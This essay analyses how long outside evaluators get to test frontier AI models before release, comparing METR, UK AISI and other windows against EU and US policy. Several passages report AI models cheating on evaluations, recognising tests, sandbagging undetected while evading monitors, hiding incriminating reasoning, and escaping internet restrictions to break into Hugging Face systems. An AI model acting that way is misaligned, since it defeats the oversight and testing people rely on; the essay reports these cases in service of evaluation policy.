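The later checkpoint scored 52 per cent on 322 questions about practical virology, making it the first OpenAI model to outscore every human expert who had taken the test. Eight days was plenty for this kind of measurement, and SecureBio could run each set of questions at least ten times.

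SecureBio had more trouble with nine tasks that required the model to use biological design software. OpenAI had switched off the system-level filters that block dangerous biology, but the model still often refused, which left too few answers for firm conclusions. A version trained not to refuse would have helped more than another week of testing. OpenAI writes in the system card that it gave CAISI a checkpoint with reduced refusals for its biology tests, but doesn't say how long CAISI had it.

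SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it couldn't say how robust they were. Harmless-sounding wording weakened the refusals in some conversations. OpenAI then released a slightly different version, and SecureBio planned to rerun its tests on it.

### Releases with no published length

Google is missing from the table because miclchen lists no 2025 Google model. METR evaluated a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025 but doesn't say how long the work took. The latest public figure for Google is therefore the "number of weeks" that outside testers had with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024.

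Information on testing length is also scarcer after GPT-5.5. miclchen has no figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. METR describes its access to GPT-5.6 Sol in detail but doesn't say how long it lasted. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, done with Anthropic and dated September 22, 2026, but doesn't give its length. METR's list has no report on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the consultancy Futurum Group, mentions tests by UK AISI and Apollo but not how long they took.

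METR lists six evaluation reports that it wrote in partnership with developers in 2025 and only two so far in 2026. The figures are missing partly because METR, the evaluator that most often published its dates, has been writing fewer of these reports.

OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of safety concerns about the model's cybersecurity ability, according to The Next Web (2026). The delay may not have given outside evaluators more time with the model, since a company can use the time to build safeguards.

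### Does a small update need less testing?

Several of these releases were small improvements on a model that evaluators had already tested. If the earlier model was far below the danger level, the evaluator mainly has to check that the new one is only slightly more capable.

METR had already judged that further development would be low-risk as long as the gain in capability was no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it then checked that OpenAI had made no important change to the model's design, training incentives or access to tools, and that the model's results were on trend. For example, the model failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours, just as GPT-5 had.

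METR also tried to assess OpenAI models that didn't exist yet. From the past rate of improvement, it estimated that they would reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, still below the level at which it would expect catastrophic risks of the kinds it studies. If such a forecast is right, evaluators can spend less time on each new version. But METR warned that a breakthrough could disrupt the trend, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

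Anthropic had made the idea a formal rule. A model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met that threshold if its effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, had grown at least fourfold in areas relevant to risk, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Otherwise, Anthropic's policy was that "no further testing is necessary". Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4.5 was below the threshold, but still ran a large set of automated tests and adopted stricter safeguards as a precaution.

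Comparing a new model only with its predecessor can miss gains that add up over several releases. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI compared the model's knowledge of biochemistry with GPT-5.4's and had decided in advance to investigate a jump of 30 percentage points. The score rose only from 30.97 to 32.32 per cent, but two updates that each gained 25 points would take a model from 31 to 81 per cent without triggering an investigation. Anthropic's six-month clause partly addresses this problem. To avoid it, CAISI compared GPT-5.5 with a version of GPT-5 from the previous summer, several releases back, and saw no broad increase in dangerous biological ability.

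A small change in version number can also be misleading. UK AISI had only three working days with Opus 4.6. Yet the model did so well on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that most of them could no longer rule out the next risk level, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A small improvement over the last model is reassuring only if the last model was well below the threshold for the next risk level. As models approach that threshold, evaluators have to measure the remaining distance, and a small update may need more testing than a large one did two years earlier.

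### Why models that recognise tests need more time

The argument for shorter tests also depends on the old tests still working. METR thought that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise that it was doing one of METR's tasks. When a model can do that, an evaluator can rerun old tests quickly but doesn't know how far to trust the results. OpenAI's deployment simulation avoids much of this problem, but only for everyday behaviour.

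There is some evidence that being aware of a test changes how a model behaves. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of this awareness in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic could do this because it has access to the model's internals.

Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. METR detected more of it than in any public model it had evaluated in the same basic scaffold. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still judged, from the long-term trend and test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far beyond others. METR didn't have enough long tasks that the model couldn't cheat on, and building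 those takes longer than any window in the table.

GPT-6 Astra may be even harder to evaluate. OpenAI reports that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

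METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. It wrote that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluators test a checkpoint through an online connection. METR thinks such testing before release can never show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

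## Minimum testing periods, government access and continuous assessment, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their systems before release, according to the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The commitments set no minimum testing period, so a developer could meet them with six months of testing or with one week.

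The companies' own rules are just as open-ended. Charnock and colleagues quote several of them in their paper on embedded assessments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a policy of involving outside parties in their tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties release to risk reduction instead of a date. The company won't deploy a model with a high-risk capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This is sensible because testing is meant to find and reduce risks, however long that takes, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept the promise from the length of testing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk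 model without comparable protections.

### The European figure of 20 business days

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chairs of the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text.

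Companies that sign the code agree to give testing teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues overstate this when they call it a requirement in one passage of their paper on access, because a company could argue that a particular test needed less time.

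The 20 days apply to a developer's own testing staff as well as to outside evaluators. They also include work that doesn't require the model, such as designing a test, so the figure doesn't exactly match an access window or active testing time. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a period of access, which is what it means in practice for an evaluator who can't debug anything until a checkpoint arrives.

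On that reading, hardly any documented release has met it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on the day the Commission published the code, 20 business days before the launch, and sent OpenAI its preliminary results on the 17th business day. The windows of about a week for later models fall far short. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no developer appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

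Under the code, testing teams should also have resources that extra testing time can't replace: the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat their runs, and engineers who can spot when a software bug or a refusal makes the model look less capable than it is.

A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases, one of which is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two can materially increase the risk. Minor gains in ability are allowed if they don't materially add to the risk. Any model already on the market when the code came out can serve as the reference, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks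 unacceptable. This exemption might cover a small update but shouldn't cover a new flagship that clearly beats its predecessor.

The other case is when a company has searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, which is separate from the testing period. Who counts as qualified is also open to argument. The code lists some basic conditions, but the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that its AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 how independent and qualified these evaluators should be.

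Signing the code is voluntary. The AI Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign, and the code is one way to show that they meet them. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. But following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that allows 15 business days for testing hasn't automatically broken the law.

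Much therefore depends on the AI Office, which has to judge each company's case. The chairs thought it needed far more people and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests the code might also influence what people expect of developers outside Europe.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should also get relevant information about the system prompt, the training data, the developer's own results and known weaknesses. Evaluators with little time could then read about a weakness instead of having to rediscover it. For the number of testing days, Charnock and colleagues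 rely on the European code, not AEF-1.

### Up to 30 days for the US government

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme for testing new models:

1. Officials measure a model's hacking ability with a classified set of benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
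2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the scheme. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 business days, ignoring public holidays, so the longest access in the American scheme is about as long as the shortest period the European code considers appropriate for most tests.

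An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials pushed for 14 days. Trump had planned to sign the order about two weeks earlier, but the signing was postponed over industry concerns about overregulation, Washington Technology reports in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

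The order's 30-day access period ends when other trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before a public release. That would leave more time for testing, though the government wouldn't necessarily do it. Washington Technology instead describes the 30 days as access before the public release.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. If officials found something alarming during the 30 days, they could warn the developer but couldn't use the order to stop the release. Levi and colleagues note that a company faces no penalty for staying out, but they think it might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner for other companies' models. They advise developers to plan for the 30 days and customers to expect possible delays, so the scheme could delay some releases even though it is voluntary.

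The scheme also covers only the danger from hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. Washington Technology links the order to worries about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models with strong hacking abilities.

### UK AISI loses early access

UK AISI had always depended on companies' goodwill for access to models, and in September 2026 it did not receive several of them before release. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute early access, although American testing bodies had it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic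 had said no organisation outside the US had access.

On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico's sources said the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because "they're American companies". Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its article.

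The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This fits the official's account if American testers finished early enough to leave the British testers some time. In 2024 the two governments' institutes worked side by side. If they now have to take turns, a longer American test shortens the British one unless the developer delays the launch.

### Tests during training

In July 2026, models under internal testing at OpenAI got around their internet restrictions and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More weeks of testing just before launch would have come too late to prevent this, because such testing guards only against dangers that begin with release.

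As early as December 2023, in its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", according to the passage thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. If a model's effective compute grew sixteenfold after its first test, OpenAI would have to test it four more times (2^4 = 16), whether that growth took a week or a year.

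thezvi saw two weaknesses in OpenAI's approach. The company might fail to anticipate a sudden jump in ability, which is when a warning would matter most. Its staff might also treat the safety requirements as boxes to tick.

OpenAI's later documents keep the idea but are less specific. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, and uses them to plan both training and launches. Since April 2025, the company's rules have required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "critical" level, even if it has no plans to release the model. Its Safety Advisory Group can ask for more tests or stronger protections before recommending a release. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says only that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

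The European code combines the two approaches. Companies run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or computing power. If the results are worrying, they test in more depth. They also have to do a full assessment before the model goes on the market. The lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards for rigour, so the 20 business days apply only to the full assessment.

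### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders learn little from tests during training if only the developer's staff run them. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, with the kind of access an employee has to its systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already do this in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often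 unreliable.

Neither job tested a new model before release, so METR's three weeks at Anthropic are not comparable to its three weeks with GPT-5.

Afterwards Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement with embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI. In autumn 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, and said this also supported its promise of independent assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

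| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after the main training |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training runs, to find faults and improve alignment |

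The evaluators can get checkpoints, source code and training data, and can talk with OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. This could spare them some of the trial and error that METR needed with o1. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though, so it is closer to development support than to inspection. ITPro doesn't give a length for any of the four assessments.

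In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They accept periodic visits only as a stopgap. The developer could remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluator would say whether the missing parts affected its conclusions. Serious problems that the developer left unsolved would go to its board. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators inside a company may see trade secrets unrelated to their work.

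### Why the window becomes a poorer measure

Suppose three evaluators work permanently inside a company that releases a model every six weeks. Together they have 90 working days for each release, far more than most outside testers have had. But if the final version arrives three working days before the launch, they can spend at most nine working days on it between them, and only if they drop all other work. Their access window could be described as permanent, six weeks or three days, depending on whether one counts their time at the company, the release cycle or their time with the final version.

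It is also becoming less clear when the pre-release testing period ends. Mythos 5.1 launched only to approved partners, and under the American scheme, covered models are expected to go to trusted partners first. Testing can continue while these partners use a model, but they may already be exposed to its faults.

Lists of testing windows before release leave out the models that companies hold back, which are the cases where testing had the greatest effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its flagship model, because the model hadn't stayed within the scope of its tasks. It has no release date, so nobody can calculate its testing window.

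### What a fixed minimum is still good for

Even with continuous assessment, people who thought ten days was too short for testing o1-preview would still have reasons to want a fixed minimum. An evaluator who follows a model through training knows it well, but a late change can still affect test results, as it did with o1-preview's hacking scores. A minimum testing period for the final version would give evaluators time to notice such effects.

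A binding minimum would also protect testers from pressure to meet a launch date, so staff in the position of GPT-4o's testers wouldn't have to plead for more time. It would be easier to enforce than continuous testing, because a regulator can count days but has to take much more on trust when a company says its testing is continuous.

Some evaluators will probably stay outside the companies. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded assessments start with monitoring AI agents, limits on what those agents can do, and alignment. Biological weapons are not among the first subjects, so specialists such as SecureBio would still need time with each model, as would UK AISI if it gets access again.

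It is hard to decide when a minimum testing period should start. If it starts with the first checkpoint, a developer can satisfy a 20-day rule and still change the model on the 19th day. But restarting the period after every change would give developers a reason not to fix faults they find late. One solution would be to require four weeks of testing with a near-final model, then a shorter fixed period, perhaps five business days, with the exact version the company intends to release. Developers could make urgent safety fixes without restarting the four weeks, as long as the evaluators got to test them.

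## Whether the record shows a break in 2025

The table lists the testing lengths given in public documents and press reports for models released between March 2023 and April 2026. Where an evaluator gives only the period in which it worked, the table treats that period as the evaluator's access window.

| Model | Release | Measure | Tester | Length | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Elapsed time | – | 195–225 days | Developer |
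| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Access window | Outside red team | About six months | Press interviews |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Active testing time | Outside red team | 10–40 hours each | Press interviews |
| GPT-4 image input | September 2023 | Elapsed time | – | About nine months or more | Developer |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Access window | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Developer |
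| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Internal evaluation period | OpenAI staff | One week, or nine days | Press, mostly anonymous sources |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Access window | Outside red team | About ten weeks | Developer |
| o1-preview, o1-mini | September 2024 | Access window | Outside red team | Five to six weeks | Developer |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Access window | METR | 12 days | Developer and evaluator |
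| o1-preview | September 2024 | Access window | METR | 6 days (later checkpoint) | Developer and evaluator |
| o1 | December 2024 | Access window | Outside red team | Five to nine weeks | Developer |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Access window | METR | 7 days | Developer and evaluator |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Active testing time | METR | One week for most of the work | Evaluator |
| o3, o4-mini | April 2025 | Access window | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Developer; evaluator |
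| o3 | April 2025 | Unclear | Some testers | Less than a week | Press, anonymous sources |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Access window | METR | Up to 28 days | Evaluator |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Access window | Microsoft red team | "Several weeks" | Developer |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Access window | Prompt-injection red team | Two weeks | Developer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Access window | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each | Developer; researchers |
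| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Access window | METR | "Two weeks" | Evaluator |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Access window | UK AISI | 8 days | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Access window | CAISI | One week | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Access window | UK AISI | 3 working days | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Access window | CAISI | One week | Developer |
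| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Access window | SecureBio | 8 days | Developer |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Active testing time | SecureBio | About 22 hours of conversation in total | Evaluator |

Only access windows have enough figures to compare across models. The only elapsed times are for versions of GPT-4, and the only internal evaluation period is for GPT-4o. The Financial Times' sources said in April 2025 that OpenAI's own staff had lost time as well as the outside testers, but a single internal figure can't show whether the staff did.

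### How far to trust miclchen's list

Many of these figures also appear in miclchen's list, which runs to April 2026. It has 13 entries: eight for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and one for Google DeepMind. The list includes only models for which a public document gives an exact or approximate testing length. Only four of the 13 came out before 2025, so a comparison of testing before and after January 2025 has much less data for the earlier period.

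An AI model did the research, but anyone can check most entries against the documents they quote. The quotations for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match the originals. At least one attribution is doubtful. The list credits a paper by Stein and colleagues with the sentence that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Charnock and colleagues have the same sentence in their first footnote, citing Anthropic. Both papers may contain it. The length of the testing period doesn't depend on which paper is the source, since UK AISI got the model seven days before launch.

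The original documents have errors too. OpenAI's web page for the o3 system card has a publication date of March 1, 2024, more than a year before the company released o3. A program that sorted the models by that date would wrongly put o3 before GPT-4o.

### Three readings of the table

If the change in US policy in January 2025 shortened testing, comparable testing periods should be longer before that date than after it. If testing shrank steadily, most periods should be shorter than the one before, under both administrations. The third possibility is that most of the shrinking happened in 2023 and 2024, and later periods varied with no clear trend.

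A fair comparison of testing times across releases needs the same evaluator, the same developer and the same method of measurement. Only two pairs of evaluator and developer have three or more comparable figures: METR and OpenAI, with figures for five releases, and UK AISI and Anthropic, with figures for three.

### Which releases reach 20 business days?

The published testing periods are in calendar days, working days or weeks, so the count below uses only weekdays. It includes the first and last days and excludes the US Labor Day holiday in September 2024.

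For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday, July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on Friday, August 1. That makes two business days in the first week and five in each of the next three:

2 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 17

If METR kept its access until the day before the launch on August 7, it had three more days, for a total of 20.

| Model | Evaluator | Period | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|
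| o1-mini | METR | August 28 to September 9, 2024 | 8 |
| o1-preview (later checkpoint) | METR | September 3 to 9, 2024 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3, o4-mini | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 10–11, or 15 |
| GPT-5 | METR | July 10 to August 1, 2025 | 17 (20 to the day before launch) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | November 4 to 14, 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | From September 22, 2025, for less than a week | At most 5 |
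| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13, 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9, 2026 | 6 |

Each of CAISI's one-week windows is five business days. So GPT-5 is the only release in the table that could have reached the European figure of 20 business days, and only if METR still had access in the last week. The count for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes Veterans Day, a US public holiday, because OpenAI wrote to METR that day.

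METR says its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took "two weeks", but the log it published covers only 11 calendar days. METR may have rounded its "three weeks" for o3 in the same way. Fifteen calendar days can fall in three working weeks, which would explain why OpenAI's figure was lower.

The testing windows for OpenAI's earlier models don't show that anyone had 20 business days to design, debug and run a single evaluation. The red teams had more than 20 business days overall, since even five weeks is 25, but those windows covered a series of versions, and for GPT-4o different groups worked in different phases.

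According to miclchen, the AEF-1 standard also says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days for "substantially novel systems." OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was surely one of those, but METR had ten business days to test it, including the time it spent on an early checkpoint it received on August 26.

### METR's windows at OpenAI got longer, then shorter

METR had 5 business days to test OpenAI's model in September 2024, then 5, 10–15, 17 and 9 business days for the models it tested in 2025. On these numbers, no 2025 window was shorter than the one in September 2024.

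The case for a break is stronger if the comparison starts earlier, with o1-preview. METR had some version of that model for ten business days, but had only five with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released about five weeks after Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. However, OpenAI didn't consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, which may be why METR had less time with it, and by April METR again had at least ten days.

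GPT-5 is harder to explain as part of a break. It came out more than six months after the change in policy, yet OpenAI gave METR its longest testing window for it, and METR called the evaluation "a big step forward". A shorter window would have been more likely if the new policy had made OpenAI less willing to let outsiders test its models.

This test is weak because it has only one release from before 2025. Nobody knows how much METR's windows would have varied from model to model under the old policy, so the lack of a sharp fall in February isn't strong evidence against a break, just as a sharp fall would have been weak evidence of one.

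A steady decline fits the record less well. If o1-mini's eight days is taken as the autumn 2024 figure, the testing windows for the five releases were 8, 5, 10–15, 17 and 9 days, in order of release. Of the ten possible pairs of releases, the later model had the longer window in seven and the shorter one in three. Under a steady decline, the later model would have had the shorter window in all ten.

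The same numbers don't establish that testing windows were growing. Five different lengths can come in 120 possible orders, and in 29 of those, the later window is the longer one in at least seven of the ten pairs. A random order would therefore look this much like an increase about a quarter of the time (29/120 ≈ 0.24).

### UK AISI's windows at Anthropic

UK AISI had at most five business days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, six with Opus 4.5 and three with Opus 4.6. The drop from six days to three, in about ten weeks, is the best evidence for a recent decline. But CAISI had a one-week window for both Opus models, so Anthropic didn't cut every evaluator's time. UK AISI could also reuse its tests from November, so it may have needed less time with Opus 4.6.

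All three releases came after January 2025, so this series can't show whether Anthropic gave evaluators more time before then. UK AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, but described its access only as "limited". The case for a break would be much stronger if that access lasted four weeks, and very weak if it lasted four days.

### The early fall depends on GPT-4

The record best fits a decline in testing time before 2025, though this reading depends on joining two different series. OpenAI's outside red teams had about 65 to 80 per cent less time with o1 than with GPT-4, and that whole decline came before Trump took office in January 2025. METR's access windows then varied between 5 and 17 business days without a clear trend.

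Most of the fall in testing time came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 was unusual because OpenAI was still building its testing system at the time. Without GPT-4, the time spent on red-teaming falls from ten weeks to somewhere between five and nine, which might just be ordinary variation.

Nobody has published a directly comparable red-team window for 2025 either. OpenAI says only that Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 for "several weeks", and it skipped direct human red teaming for GPT-4.5. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether red-team windows kept shrinking in 2025.

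METR's history doesn't show an early fall in testing time, since it had no time with GPT-4o before release. It is unknown how long its predecessor team at the Alignment Research Center had with GPT-4.

### How comparing different measures exaggerates the fall

TechBriefly set the six months that testers had for GPT-4 against "under a week" for o3. Here is what happens to the size of the change when the measure stays the same, and when it doesn't:

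| Comparison | Same measure? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's elapsed time (195–225 days) to METR's access to o3 (15 days) | No | Down 92–93% |
| GPT-4's six months to "less than a week" for some o3 testers | Probably not | Down at least 96% |
| Red team's access, GPT-4 to o1 | Yes | Down about 65–80% |
| METR's access, later o1-preview checkpoint (6 days) to o3 (15 days) | Roughly | Up 150% |

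OpenAI hasn't published when o3's main training ended, so the first-row comparison is impossible. The time between the end of that training and o3's release could have been two months or eight.

The second row is closer to a fair comparison, because both figures measure testers' time. But "some testers" may have had unusually little time, and METR had at least twice as long with the same model. The 96 per cent figure depends on comparing the whole red team's window for GPT-4 with the shortest one for o3.

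The fall was real, since testers who once had months with a changing model had weeks by the end of 2024. But no like-for-like figures support the drop of more than 90 per cent.

### Who publishes a length, and when

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them written in partnership with a developer. miclchen found a testing time for six of those 12, all dated between September 2024 and November 2025. The list has a gap of almost 17 months after the first report and another of seven months before the June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

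METR (2025) said in its November progress report that it would periodically assess each AI company as a whole instead of focusing on a single model, which helps explain the second gap. So a shortage of new figures doesn't mean that developers have stopped giving evaluators time.

The published testing lengths aren't a random sample. METR wrote its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the reports. METR says that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, a developer has more reason to let an evaluator publish a long testing period than a short one. Evaluators have the opposite incentive, because a short testing period helps excuse a tentative result. I don't know which effect is larger.

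Even for GPT-5, the record doesn't show how long most of the safety tests lasted. OpenAI says outside groups assessed the model's autonomy, scheming, deception, hacking ability and planning of laboratory work. METR's 28-day testing period was only one of several.

The models also differed in importance. METR had its longest testing window for GPT-5, a flagship, and shorter ones for an incremental update and a model that OpenAI didn't consider frontier. OpenAI may have given METR more time with more important models in 2025, in which case there was no trend, but its treatment of o1-preview doesn't fit that pattern.

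How much testers can learn in a day has also changed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its programming software, the kind of help METR had lacked with o1. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), however, researchers said they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Two weeks on such a connection may be less useful than one week on a fast one.

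Some of Axios' sources also said in July 2026 that they were getting days instead of weeks to test models. The Financial Times' sources had already complained of having just days in April 2025. These accounts can both be right if testers got more time in between, as METR did with GPT-5, or if the two outlets spoke to different testers with different access. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that some recent evaluations had been longer, but that outside evaluators were still getting days rather than weeks.

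### Competition and more frequent releases

Competition is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because people close to OpenAI blamed it for the rush. They cited Google for GPT-4o and several rivals, including DeepSeek with its R1 model, for o3. Competitive pressure existed under both presidents, so it can explain short tests in 2024 as easily as those in 2025.

Competitive pressure can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI was also under plenty of pressure in August 2025, when it gave METR its longest testing window. A company facing competition can still choose to start outside testing earlier.

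More frequent releases fit the long-term fall in testing time quite well. Leaving aside GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then four months to o1-preview and another 12 weeks to o1. Red-team windows shrank over the same period. But METR's testing windows didn't follow the release schedule in 2025. OpenAI released o3 48 days after GPT-4.5, and METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5.

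Frequent releases also take up evaluators' time. METR published three reports in 2024 and nine in 2025. Five of those nine came out between February 12 and April 16, including two on DeepSeek models that METR tested without the company's involvement. METR says it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and its own staffing may have limited that work as much as Anthropic's schedule did.

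New tests are also getting expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, however long testers had access to the model.

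### Automation

OpenAI's preferred explanation is automation, which is reasonable for tests that a computer can repeat. But automation doesn't explain GPT-4o's week of testing, which depended heavily on people, or why an outside evaluator should get the model later.

Some automated tests are slow, too. In one that OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, the model tries to solve 75 data-science competitions and has 24 hours for each, or up to 100 hours in some experiments. The company can run the attempts side by side, but a 100-hour attempt still takes more than four days. An evaluator with a seven-day window could run a test of that length once, but couldn't repeat it in full if something went wrong. This problem will get worse as models take on longer tasks.

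The best way to test OpenAI's explanation would be to compare how long its internal evaluations took before and after it automated the work. If they got shorter while covering just as much, OpenAI would have a good case. But it has not published those durations for its 2025 models.

### Policy

US policy changes after Biden left office can't have started the decline in testing time, because it had already begun in 2024. That year, GPT-4o was tested for one week, and METR had six days with o1-preview.

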